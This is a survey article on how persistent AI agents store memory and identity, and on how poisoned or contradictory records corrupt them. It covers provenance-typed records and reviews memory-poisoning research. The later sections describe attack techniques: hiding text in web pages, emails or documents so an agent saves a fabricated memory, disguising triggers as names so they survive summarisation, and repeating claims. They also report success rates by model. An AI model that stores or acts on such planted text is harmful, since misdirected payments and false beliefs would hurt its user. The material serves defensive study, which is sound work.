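# Robustness of persistent AI agent memory and identity to poisoned or contradictory records

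## How a persistent agent keeps a past and who can write to it

A persistent agent is an AI agent that keeps stored state between sessions and acts on it later. Such agents usually run on a large language model. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. During a conversation, the model works from the context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and that text is lost when the session ends. Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code says that every session starts with a fresh context window. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says that the agent's model remembers only what the software saves to disk. A bigger context window improves recall within a session, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, but nothing in it carries over to the next session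 by itself.

To have a past, the agent needs a memory store, which consists of files, a database or summaries kept outside the weights. Before or during each session, software copies some of that text into the context window, and the model continues from there. The agent has no other record of its past, so anyone who can change the stored text can change what the agent takes its past to be.

Suppose an assistant has worked for the same user for a year, reading her mail, drafting her replies and sending out her invoices. Its memory store contains the line "On 3 March the user told me to send invoices to a new account." This is an autobiographical record, meaning a stored statement about the agent's own actions, observations, instructions or promises, or about its user. The assistant should follow the record if it is true, but following a false one would send her customers' payments to a stranger.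 The model itself has no memory of 3 March to check the record against.

### Writing, consolidation, retrieval and use

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows false content through five memory systems, reduce the life of a memory to two operations per session. With t as the number of the session:

retrieved text(t) = retrieve(memory(t − 1), request(t))

memory(t) = update(memory(t − 1), transcript(t))

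The user's request determines which part of the old memory is retrieved. After the session, the software updates the memory from the transcript, which contains the user's messages, the agent's answers, and every email, web page and tool result the agent read. The update can therefore draw on a stranger's email just as it draws on the user's own words.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels through which an agent's memory is written. An explicit instruction ("remember that...") makes the agent store what the instruction contains. A standing rule in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model, may tell the agent to save anything relevant, and the model then judges what qualifies. When the context window fills up or the session closes, the software may have the model condense the conversation into a note. Some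 agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The model decides what to keep and how to word it in every channel except the first, where the incoming text determines the record.

The assistant could store the new account number as a fact, an experience ("I sent the April invoices there and the task succeeded"), or a step in its billing procedure. Dash and colleagues regard procedures as the highest-impact target, since the agent loads them and carries them out.

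Consolidation is the rewriting of many records, or of a long conversation, into a shorter stored summary. This loses information, and Menon (2026) observes in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* that the summarising model must select what to keep before anyone knows which questions will come. Lin and colleagues note that even a summariser authorised to edit the store can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. For example, after a few rounds of shortening, a user's remark that they might change banks could be stored as an instruction to change them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats summarising as a point of attack, because a false premise that survives it becomes one of the agent's stable beliefs.

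Retrieval may rank stored records by similarity of meaning to the request, shared keywords, recency or an importance score, and it returns those that rank highest (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*). A record can therefore stay in the store for months without being retrieved. Some agents load their main memory file without ranking. Claude Code, for example, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation and reads more detailed files on demand.

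In the last step, the model reads the retrieved text in its context window alongside the request. It may act on the text, ignore it or give more weight to something else, so a false record can influence the agent but does not force it to act. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells users who need a guarantee to use code that runs regardless of what the model decides.

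### Memory, identity record and persona

The invoice line is part of the assistant's memory, while its name and the rule that only the account holder may change payment details are part of its identity. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes memory, which it calls "revisable experience", from an identity contract with six parts: the agent's core properties and name; its lineage and relationships; its mission and lasting commitments; its values, with an order of precedence for when they conflict; its characteristic ways of working; and the rules under which any of this may change. An identity record is the stored statement of this contract. New experience should revise memory continually, but it should change the identity record only through the contract's rules for change.

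An agent's lineage is the sequence of recorded events from which its present state was built. The term is useful because two assistants can start from the same files and become different agents. If someone inserts a false event into the sequence, the agent's name and values stay the same, but the history behind them is wrong.

A persona is only a described role. An instruction such as "Answer like a patient accountant" sets how the model sounds, and the model can drop the role when the conversation ends without losing anything.

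Even an intact identity record does not guarantee that the agent will express it. Zhao and Zhao installed synthetic identities in agents whose software reloaded the identity file for every fresh conversation. The agents named the earlier identity they descended from in all 48 answers when asked directly, but in only 1 of 48 when asked to describe themselves and where they came from. When a follow-up prompt asked for the specific fields, 7 of 8 self-descriptions included all three identifiers checked, compared with none under the vaguer wording. The samples are small, with one answer per condition and models from a single provider, but they are enough to warn against assuming that information missing from an answer is also missing from the record.

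Current products tend to store all of this as plain text that a user can open in an editor. The table draws on Nous Research's Hermes Agent guide *Which File Does What?*, OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and Anthropic's documentation.

| Software | File | Contents | Who writes it | When it loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | SOUL.md | Identity, personality, tone | The user, from a starter file | Start of every session |
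| Hermes Agent | MEMORY.md, USER.md | The agent's notes; a profile of the user | The agent | Start of session, as a fixed snapshot |
| OpenClaw | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | Persona, tone and boundaries; name | Setup creates them; the user can edit them | SOUL.md every session |
| OpenClaw | MEMORY.md, daily logs | Lasting facts and decisions; each day's events | The agent; the user can edit them | MEMORY.md in private sessions only; recent logs at the start |
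| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md | Standing instructions | The user | Start of every session |
| Claude Code | MEMORY.md, topic files | Notes from corrections and preferences | The agent | Start of the index; topic files on demand |

These categories overlap in practice. Nous Research calls SOUL.md the agent's primary identity, but says it contains personality, tone and style, which is closer to a persona than to a contract with a lineage and rules of change. Using separate files doesn't create a barrier either. OpenClaw, for example, keeps persona, name and memory in one folder, which is also the working directory for the agent's file tools.

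Menon argues for storing the memory log and identity in separate files because an agent that loses either one keeps the other. This is a sensible defense against deletion, but it does much less against falsification, since Menon's calculation of what survives assumes that a failed file contributes nothing, while a forged record keeps contributing false information.

### Who can put text in front of the agent

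Text from a web page can enter an assistant's memory, even though the page has no permission to edit it, because a language model takes in the system prompt, the user's message, the page and the old memories as one sequence of text. Dash and colleagues point to two resulting weaknesses. The model has no built-in boundary between instructions and material it is only meant to read, and it cannot reliably tell which statement came from which source when several share the context window.

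The user can write to memory by talking to the agent, and is the only party whose words it ought to store and obey. People who write web pages, documents or emails, or who control the output of a tool such as a search service or a calendar, can write to memory only when the agent reads their text and keeps some of it. Another agent can send messages or write to a store that several agents share. A false record written to a shared store enters an agent's memory without that agent having read anything suspicious. Lin and colleagues include this spread between agents in their survey, while Dash and colleagues leave shared stores out.

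Researchers mostly study outside attackers with little access. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can only place text where the agent will come across it. This attacker cannot open the memory store, change the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the model's reasoning, and does not know which model is running. Yang and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to a single addition to a single tool result, with no later contact. Some earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could insert records directly, which Zang and colleagues argue may not hold in many real deployments.

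Researchers also assume that some parts of the system are safe. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, excludes tampering with the model's weights, false knowledge trained into them, and side channels (indirect signals such as timing that leak information). The host computer must be assumed safe too, because anyone who can log in and edit MEMORY.md can write anything there, however carefully the model reads emails.

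These assumptions suit the study of planted text, but they leave out some of the ways a false past can arise. The assistant's line about 3 March could have any of four origins:

- A planted record: a fraudster's email describes the new account as the user's standing preference, and the agent saves that description as something she said.
- Contradictory testimony: the store names the old account, someone in the chat insists that the user changed it on 3 March, and the agent writes down the new version without establishing who is speaking or whether the change took place.
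- A request for an invented memory: the user asks what she said about invoices on 3 March, no record of that day exists, and the agent composes a plausible answer that then goes into the store.
- Retrieval drift, a change over time in what the agent recalls for the same question: the original note had her considering a new account, and a year of rewriting and selection has left only the version in which she ordered it.

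Invented and drifted memories can arise without an attacker, and contradictory testimony may come from an honest user who has misremembered. The stored sentence can be identical in all four cases, and also when the user really did give the instruction, so rereading it will not distinguish them. Provenance, the account of where a record came from and which earlier records it was derived from, could help, but Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking it in current systems. Without it, the assistant knows that the sentence is in the store but not that the evidence supports it.

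### Why one write is enough

Prompt injection is the hiding of hostile instructions in material that a model reads. Memory poisoning often begins the same way, but it causes an agent to store false or hostile content that influences later sessions. An injection confined to one session works only while the hostile text is in the context window, so the attacker must get it there each time, whereas poisoning, as Dash and colleagues put it, needs one successful write.

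Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a case much like the assistant's, in which an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context window. By then, a filter that examines the current conversation cannot detect the attack, because the request to send an invoice is genuine and the instruction to forward it comes from the agent's own notes. More generally, Lin and colleagues point out that no check on a single exchange can observe both the planting of a false record and its later use.

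Against this, poisoning has more ways to fail. Write success is the share of attempts in which the poisoned content gets into the store, in whatever wording. Retrieval success is the share in which it later comes back, and use success the share in which it then changes what the agent does. Suppose, with figures chosen purely for illustration, that the agent stores the false invoice line in 90% of attempts, that a later billing request brings it up in half of the cases where it was stored, and that the agent follows it in 60% of the cases where it came up. Then for one later request:

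0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27

The attack works 27% of the time. Reporting only the last figure, 60%, would more than double its actual success rate. Lin and colleagues give the same warning about an experiment that measured writing and later activation separately. Its activation rate covers only the cases where writing had already succeeded, so it is not the success rate of the whole attack.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured over just the cases that passed the previous step, and published rates often are not. Yang and colleagues compute retrieval success over all later sessions, including those in runs where the write failed. In the example, their figure would be 0.45, which already accounts for the failed writes, so multiplying by 0.9 again would wrongly lower the answer to 0.24. Zang and colleagues define utilisation success as the outcome of the whole chain, so their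 rate needs no multiplying.

The 27% figure is for a single request, but a stored record can affect each later one too. If the false line is in the store, each billing request has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of going wrong, and the chance that ten requests all go right is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Allowing for the one attempt in ten that never reached the store, the chance of at least one misdirected invoice is roughly 87%. This assumes that the ten requests are independent, which favors the attacker, since a record that ranks too low for one billing request will probably rank too low for a similar one. Because a stored record can affect repeated requests, Yang and colleagues report both the share of later tasks affected and the share of runs in which at least one task was affected.

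## The difference between a stored record and a supported claim

The line about 3 March can be stored, authenticated, supported or true, and these are four different properties. A record is stored if the agent's software has accepted it into memory. It is authenticated if the software has checked who sent it, for example by verifying a digital signature. It is supported if the evidence behind it satisfies the agent's rules for that kind of statement, and it is true if what it describes really happened. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, build their design for agent memory on four non-implications (⇏ means "does not imply"):

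stored ⇏ true

authenticated ⇏ true

supported ⇏ true

not supported ⇏ false

Storage is the weakest of these properties, since a store can hold a planted line as easily as a genuine one. If the user's phone signed the message of 3 March, the assistant can also verify that someone with her key sent those exact words. But the account number could still be wrong, because she may have mistyped it or copied it from a fraudster's letter. If a thief sent the message from her phone, even the statement "the user told me" is false, although the signature is valid.

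An operator might require a signed message and a confirmation from the user's email account before any change of payment details. A thief with the user's unlocked phone can supply both. The claim that the user requested the change is then supported, and the assistant has followed its rules, but she never gave the instruction. Requiring independent sources would make this fraud harder but not impossible. Conversely, if she gave the instruction aloud in a call that nobody recorded, the record is true but the assistant has no evidence for it.

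Support is still the property to design around, because the agent can check its evidence but not the past itself.

### "She said so" is not "it is so"

The user might write, "My bank has moved me to a new account, so please put that one on the invoices." This message contains an instruction and a statement of fact, which the assistant should treat differently. An instruction is neither true nor false. Once the assistant has good evidence that she gave the instruction, it can say "you told me to" and, if she has the authority, comply. Whether the new account belongs to her is a separate question, and her message is only testimony about it.

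He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, a benchmark of whether an agent's statements fit its own recorded history, write this as a rule for what goes into memory:

AssertedBy(user, X, time) ⇏ X

When the user asserts X, the agent stores the fact that she asserted it and when. The agent may add X to its beliefs only if a declared rule allows that for this kind of source. This lets the agent remember that someone told it something false without having to believe it.

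Other designs give more weight to what the user says. The extraction rules of *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of long-term work between agents and users, allow a "fact" to be stored only if it comes from a statement by the user. The assistant's own answers, tool results and retrieved text don't qualify. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an error this rule would prevent. An assistant referred to a user's friends as Linda and Mark, the user named them as Linda and Joseph, and the memory system stored Mark. The rule would also keep claims in a stranger's email from being stored as facts. However, *DyadMem* requires only that a third party could verify a fact, not that one has, so if a user misremembers her account number, the wrong number qualifies.

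### Typed records and the rule against promotion

To keep testimony, observation and guesswork apart, He and Yu give every record a role and link it to the records from which it was derived. Each record also carries a period of validity and a list of who may see it. Five of the roles matter most for the invoice example:

- **Observed event:** something the agent's own equipment captured, such as the mail software's log entry that an invoice went out at 14:02 on 5 March.
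- **Attributed report:** an authenticated message stored together with its author, such as the user's signed message of 3 March.
- **Interpretation:** a conclusion drawn from reports, such as "the user wants all future invoices paid into the new account."
- **Model prior:** something the language model produces from its training alone, such as a guess that a business changing banks will want old invoices reissued.
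- **Unverified retrieval:** text that the agent fetched and nobody authenticated, such as an attachment with new bank details.

(The full scheme has nine roles. The other four are mechanical derivations, recorded beliefs, probabilistic interpretations and hypotheses.)

Before the software accepts a record as an observed event, it checks the device, the path by which the data arrived, the content and the timestamp. Before it accepts a record as an attributed report, it checks the author, the channel and the exact text. Even a perfectly authenticated message can support only an attributed report, because the assistant received the message but did not witness what the message describes.

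The central safeguard is a rule against promotion. Let D be the set of records on which a new record depends:

if any record in D is unverified, the new record cannot be an observed event or an attributed report

"Unverified" covers model priors, unverified retrievals, probabilistic interpretations and hypotheses. The software cannot file a record as something the user said if even one of its sources is unverified. Suppose consolidation blends a fraudster's email about the new account with the user's genuine messages into the note "User asked for invoices to go to the new account." The note depends partly on the email, so it doesn't qualify, however many genuine messages went into it. Repeating or rewording the note doesn't change this, because each new version inherits the dependency. Promotion creates a new record linked to the original instead of overwriting it, so an auditor can trace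 the note back to the email.

A fraudster can still get a report admitted under his own name. If his email passes authentication, the store may correctly contain "this sender wrote on 3 March that the user has a new account." This does no harm as long as the attribution survives, and He and Yu require any interpretation built on a report to preserve that attribution. But their absolute prohibition covers only observed events and attributed reports. The operator's policy determines whether unverified text may contribute to an interpretation or a recorded belief, so a careless policy would allow a false claim to influence either.

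Other researchers have arrived at similar designs. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats each memory as evidence that needs a source, a period of validity and a note of any conflict. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrow source monitoring from psychology, where it means distinguishing what one perceived from what one inferred or imagined. Their system separates verbatim evidence, search cues and factual claims. Only claims may serve as facts, and each must point to at least one verbatim passage.

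They tested it on BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 long dialogues, using GPT-4.1-mini. It scored 37.5 out of 100 on knowing when to abstain, against 25.0 for the best of five other memory systems. On resolving contradictions, it scored 32.3, against 20.6. The gains are considerable, but the scores are still poor, and a stronger model might raise or lower them.

### What a missing record shows

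Suppose the user asks whether she mentioned a new account on 3 March, and the store contains nothing about that day. The assistant can usually justify saying "I have no record of it", but not the stronger claim "You didn't".

A closed-world rule treats whatever the records lack as false. Applied to everything, it would be absurd, since no agent records everything. He and Yu therefore limit it in *The Situated Identity Test* to areas where someone has declared the records complete, specifying the kind of fact, the person or thing concerned, and the period:

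if the records are declared complete for this kind of fact, and contain no X up to time t, then X had not happened by t

The paper's example of a complete area is a household's pets in 2021, where the records are declared to list every pet. If they list one pet, a claim about a second is unsupported, even if nobody had thought of that animal as a possibility. Records of eating cereal are not declared complete, so a missing breakfast entry doesn't show that nobody ate cereal.

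For the assistant, the log of outgoing invoices could qualify if every invoice has to pass through the software that writes the log. An empty entry for 3 March then means the assistant sent no invoice that day. A full archive of chat messages might support "you didn't tell me in this chat," but has no bearing on what she said by phone. MEMORY.md could not support a denial, because a model chose what went into it. Chen and colleagues found that memory systems omit and fabricate information while extracting and updating memories, and a summary with either error is a bad basis for saying that something never happened.

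A benchmark's designers write the entire history, so they can declare parts of it complete, but an operator has to make that declaration true and keep it true. If a crash deletes one log entry, the closed-world rule leads the agent to confidently deny something that happened. Bookkeeping is particularly exposed to this. In the accounting tasks in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), missing or imagining a single transaction usually made the final settlement wrong. Models there rarely invented memories in normal use, but did so more often over hundreds of consecutive updates, roughly as many as a year of invoicing involves. It is safer to base any declaration of completeness on a log that ordinary software writes, without a model deciding what to include.

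### Six standings and four acts

*The Situated Identity Test* gives a claim one of six standings relative to the agent's history and describes replies in terms of four acts. Answering means supplying the requested information. Rejecting means denying or correcting a false or unsupported premise. Abstaining means saying that one doesn't know, and withholding means declining to disclose something that is, or may be, on record.

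The table applies the standings to the assistant. It assumes that the user sent a signed message about the new account on 3 March, and that the assistant has complete logs of the invoices it sent and the documents it opened.

| Standing | Meaning | Question | Reply | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Accepted evidence backs the claim | "Which account did my January invoices name?" | "The old one." | Answer |
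| Contradicted | Accepted evidence shows otherwise | "Why did my February invoices name the new account?" | "They named the old one." | Reject |
| Not yet | The agent learned it only after the time in question | "Why did you ignore the new account on 28 February?" | "I didn't know about it until 3 March." | Reject |
| Never acquired | The agent never learned it | "What does my office lease say about subletting?" | "I have never read your lease." | Abstain |
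| Restricted | Evidence exists, but this person may not have it | A customer asks why the user changed banks. | "I can't discuss her banking." | Withhold |
| Uncertain | The evidence is missing, weak or in conflict | "Did I tell you on the phone why I changed banks?" | "I have no record of that." | Abstain |

The acts in the last column fit these particular questions, because He and Yu specify the required and forbidden acts for each question according to its wording. If the user asks "You read my lease last spring, so what does it say about subletting?", the assistant should also reject the premise. It can combine acts too. He and Yu accept a reply in which an agent denies having studied cardiology and then, as a general assistant, offers to explain bypass surgery. Similarly, the assistant could say that it hasn't read the lease and then explain what subletting clauses usually contain.

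Under this scheme, "I'm not sure" is a wrong reply when the records settle the question, such as when the invoice log establishes which account the February invoices named. An answer also fails if it contains a correct denial and a false memory, as when an agent says it never went to Paris and then describes its trip there.

Withholding information is difficult because refusing to discuss something tends to confirm that there is something to discuss. *Stored Is Not Supported*, by He and Yu, lets a policy prescribe the same reply for restricted and unknown matters. The paper also replaces the six standings with three labels, supported, unknown and unavailable, and any of these can carry a flag for conflict, staleness or withholding. Flags can record several problems with one claim, but the six standings are easier to apply to a single question.

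Whether a claim is supported also depends on the time it refers to. After a user changes banks, "her account in January was the old one" is still supported, but "her account is the old one" is not. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, notes that current benchmarks measure whether an agent can recall a fact, not whether it is still authorised to. An agent can therefore do very well on such a benchmark even if it has no way to revoke a fact the user has retracted.

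### A true event with an untrusted source

The scheme looks worst when the untrusted source is right. Suppose the user did tell the assistant to use the new account, in a voice session on 3 March, but the software crashed before saving anything. The only remaining evidence is a genuine and accurate email from her bookkeeper saying she gave the instruction, sent from an address the assistant cannot authenticate.

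The assistant stores the email as an unverified retrieval. That record cannot become an observed event or a report by the user, so the claim "you told me on 3 March" remains unsupported and uncertain. The assistant should say that it has no record of the instruction, mention the email, and ask the user whether she gave the instruction. If she confirms, the assistant can record a report attributed to her and dated today. That is enough to start using the new account and to say "you have told me that you gave this instruction on 3 March", but the assistant still has no observation of what happened on 3 March.

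So the assistant does not rely on a true memory until someone confirms it, and in the meantime an invoice may go out with the old account on it. This caution seems worthwhile for payment details, because a forged email could look exactly the same and answering a question takes the user a few seconds. It would be excessive for her preferred font. The result is also worse if the operator has incorrectly declared the voice transcripts complete. The missing session then looks like proof that the conversation never took place, and the assistant tells her that she gave no such instruction, when it should have remained uncertain.

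Milder versions of this case are common. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) audited 400 memories that models had written from two collections of long conversations. The passages cited for a memory failed to support it in 42.5% of cases in one collection and 51.0% in the other. The researchers found support for about 60% of these memories elsewhere in the earlier conversation, so a strict citation check would have discarded many sound memories.

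Losing an accurate memory can be as damaging as keeping a distorted one. On questions that needed a particular memory, removing it raised the failure rate of three models by 93 to almost 100 percentage points, while distorting it raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. Unlike a model taking a test, the assistant can ask the user when a memory is missing, but a distorted memory gives it no reason to ask.

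### Who assigns the labels

A more basic objection is that someone has to label all these records correctly, and in practice a language model does much of that work. In the system of Jin and colleagues, for instance, a model extracts the cues and writes the claims. Each claim must cite a passage, but that requirement doesn't ensure that the passage supports the claim.

Liu and Zhao measured how often this kind of work goes wrong and found that 17% to 21% of the memories remained unsupported even after the wider search. One memory described a woman as already building a sports academy and her friends as supporting that project, but in the conversation she only hoped to found it and her friends were described only as generally supportive. The invoice line could arise the same way if a remark about perhaps changing banks and a separate request to send the invoices on Friday were combined into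 an instruction that neither supports.

Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which memories to admit. The models admitted between 59% and 90% of the 78 unsupported memories, depending on the model and the checking method. More careful checking did not reliably help. When the researchers added four more details to verify, all true, one model's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. The models tested were open and of moderate size. Other models supplied most of the reference labels, and human reviewers agreed with the labels in 96% of the cases they sampled. Stronger models may do better, but an operator would need to measure that before relying on it.

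Conventional software can also misclassify what a text means. He and Yu score answers in *The Situated Identity Test* with a pattern-matching program, and an early version counted some denials as claims to remember something because of the keywords they contained. After they corrected the scoring, 69 of 384 verdicts changed.

In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu prove that an agent will make only permitted claims about its past, but they acknowledge that the proof depends on many assumptions. The store must be intact and have a definite order of versions, and every reference must lead to the exact record or to a marker that it is unavailable. Policies must be fixed and authenticated, and the system must check every outgoing message. The software must also find every relevant claim in a text and assign it the correct type. Their code implements neither the language extraction nor the origin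 checks for new observations and reports, and their 24 test cases supply hand-written structured records. The proof and the tests therefore don't show how often a deployed system would mislabel something.

The objection is weaker against labels of origin than against labels of meaning. Ordinary software can label a text as coming from the user's chat, the email tool or a web search before any model reads it. Such a label doesn't depend on a model's judgement, though it isn't foolproof, since a user can paste a stranger's words into her own message.

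The same difficulty arises with summaries, because applying the rule against promotion requires knowing which records a summary depends on. If the model lists them, the list will often be incomplete. If the software lists everything that was in the context window, the list will be complete, but a single web page will then make every note from that session unverified, including notes of what the user really said.

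He and Yu observe that structured fields and fixed templates avoid the problem for the data they cover. This works well for payment details. The software can keep the account number in a field that only an authenticated request from the user can change, so the assistant does not need to rely on a summary to know where the money should go.

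## False records planted in memory

A fraudster who wants the user's customers to pay him could plant a false fact ("the user now banks at this branch"), a false instruction ("put this account on every invoice") or a false episode ("on 3 March the user told me to change the account"). Any of these could misdirect the payment, but they affect the assistant's description of itself differently.

A false fact about the outside world, such as one about a bank, doesn't affect the assistant's account of what it did and heard. A false fact about the user corrupts part of that account, since the assistant's autobiographical records include what it knows about her. A planted instruction changes how the assistant works, but nothing else if it stays labelled as a line from a stranger's email. However, memory software can reword that line as "the user prefers...", which falsely implies that she once said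 so. A false episode adds an invented event directly to the assistant's history, and the assistant may then cite it, draw lessons from it and use it to justify later actions.

### Direct access and ordinary conversation

Early research on planted memories assumed a powerful attacker. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker write records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker also chose a trigger, a short phrase tuned so that any request containing it would fetch the planted records, while other requests would fetch ordinary ones. In one scenario, a planted record made a driving agent brake abruptly in normal traffic.

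MINJA, short for memory injection attack (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), plants false records without write access to the agent's memory. The attacker talks to the agent like any other user and supplies reasoning steps that lead from a victim's likely question to a wrong answer. The attacker shortens these steps over several exchanges, and the agent saves the bad reasoning as a record of its own work. Dong and colleagues reported injection success above 95% and attack success above 70%. However, the attacker and victim must share a memory store, and the attacker must plant a separate text for each question they want to corrupt.

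Both attacks were designed for memory that saves whatever it receives. In many current systems, a model instead extracts what seems important and rewrites it before saving. In 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues published *MemPoison*, an attack designed to survive that step and unrelated to the benchmark of the same name mentioned earlier. They tested it and the two older attacks on a plain store and on three systems that extract and rewrite: A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. Each store held 2,000 harmless entries, and the attacker normally added one poisoned entry. The table gives the share of questions containing the trigger on which the agent followed the planted content, as a range across three agents (personal, medical and financial).

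| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | *MemPoison* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

The older attacks failed because the extracting model did not keep their parts together. AgentPoison's trigger has no meaningful connection to the false content, so the model discarded the trigger as noise, stored it as a separate memory or paraphrased it until later requests no longer matched. The model also split MINJA's chain of reasoning into unconnected facts. MemPoison avoids these problems by making the trigger look like a name, which summarising models tend to copy unchanged, and by putting it in a sentence that makes no sense without the false content. When the researchers removed that sentence, the attack's success rate on Mem0 fell to zero.

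In another comparison, they planted the false content without any trigger. The three extracting systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it affected no answers to the test questions because nothing in those questions caused the software to fetch it.

The researchers who ran these re-tests were presenting a rival attack, and they had to adapt AgentPoison to conversation, which it wasn't designed for. Their low figures therefore don't refute the original ones, but they do suggest that results from a memory store that keeps everything are a poor guide to results from one that selects what to keep.

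### Documents and web pages

Users who never give strangers access to their assistant's memory can still ask it to read strangers' documents. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control only a document the assistant reads. The attacker hides text in a web page, email or code repository so that the assistant saves a fabricated memory about its user. The researchers call this method sleeper memory poisoning because the memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant.

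They built 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as how to handle files or tools. A single reusable attack text had to work across all 700 pairs. The next table shows how often each model stored the false memory using its own memory tool. It also shows how often the false memory affected the model's behaviour when it was in context and the new request was on a related subject.

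| Model | Stored: preferences and beliefs | Stored: actions | Used: preferences and beliefs | Used: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Avoiding storing a false memory and resisting its influence once it is in context are different abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories about actions, but it acted on them in 60% of cases when they were already in its context. GPT-5.4 stored nearly everything, but its conversation was the least likely to be affected by a false preference.

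Write rates also depend on the software around the model. They dropped for every model when a separate program watched the conversation and decided what to save. For preferences and beliefs, they dropped to between 13.6% and 86.4%. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude still resisted false action memories comparatively well in more permissive set-ups, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety training.

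For the step between storage and use, Pulipaka and colleagues considered three retrieval set-ups:

- Similarity search, which returns the stored memories closest in meaning to the request.
- A separate model that reads the memories and picks out the relevant ones.
- No selection at all, with every memory placed in the context window.

The main results use the separate model, which fetched the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. In the set-up without selection, a stored memory always reaches the context, so it goes unused only if the model itself disregards it.

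The researchers tested retrieval and use with memories already in place, so a model that stored few of them still faced a full set. This makes the use figures comparable in sample size, but it also means that none of them is the success rate of the whole attack. For related requests, the researchers put that rate at 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and beliefs and at 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. The 3% is close to what the separate rates imply for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

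0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037

The most quoted result is that poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. These percentages, in the last column of the table, are shares of the cases in which the memory had been retrieved. The ICML abstract of *Hidden in Memory* instead describes them as shares of successful injections, which would make the attack sound somewhat stronger than the measurement supports.

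The team also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. The team chose these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the counts show that the problem exists outside the laboratory but do not estimate how common it is.

Unlike MINJA's attacker, one who works only through documents must write a single text that survives the memory software's rewriting and then resembles requests the attacker has never seen. Zang and colleagues examined four attacks of this kind, including the sleeper attack and *Zombie Agents*, which both make the planted text closer in meaning to the victim's likely questions. Across four memory systems, this tuning cut average write success from 59.4% to 47.3%, apparently because the added material crowded out the false claim. The software's rewriting also made the planted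 text less likely to be retrieved. It came up for 77.9% of later questions after the software had processed it, compared with 93.1% when the researchers stored it unchanged.

The researchers' own attack, PipePoison, tests candidate texts on complete copies of agent systems on the attacker's computer and revises them to fix whichever stage is failing, without any contact with the victim. Across 12 combinations of agent and memory system, its end-to-end success rate was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack. It still led by 16 points on combinations the attacker had not prepared for, so an outsider doesn't need to know which assistant will read their page.

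### Statements that contain no command

A web page can contain an instruction to remember something, or it can state something false that the agent may decide to keep. Dash and colleagues trace both to nine weaknesses in how agents write to memory through the four channels described earlier.

Three of the weaknesses that let false records into memory came up earlier: models don't reliably separate instructions from other text they read, they lose track of which source a statement came from, and all sources share one context window. Two more come from the prompts. A rule to save anything "relevant" excludes very little, and the usual prompt for condensing a conversation has no instruction to treat third-party text differently from the user's.

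The remaining four are in the surrounding software:

- Nothing checks a memory between the model's decision to save it and the saving.
- An outsider can make a document long enough to force a condensation while his text is still in view.
- Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent adopts it.
- An agent that refines its own procedures counts every step that ran without an error as validated, so a false step becomes more entrenched with use.

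Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these weaknesses. The outsider can command the agent to save something, or tie the command to a reply the user is likely to give, such as agreeing to an offer. He can repeat a claim in different words so that it looks important when the agent summarizes the session. He can also state a plausible false fact, supply a record of a past task that supposedly went well, or arrange a task that teaches the agent a bad procedure.

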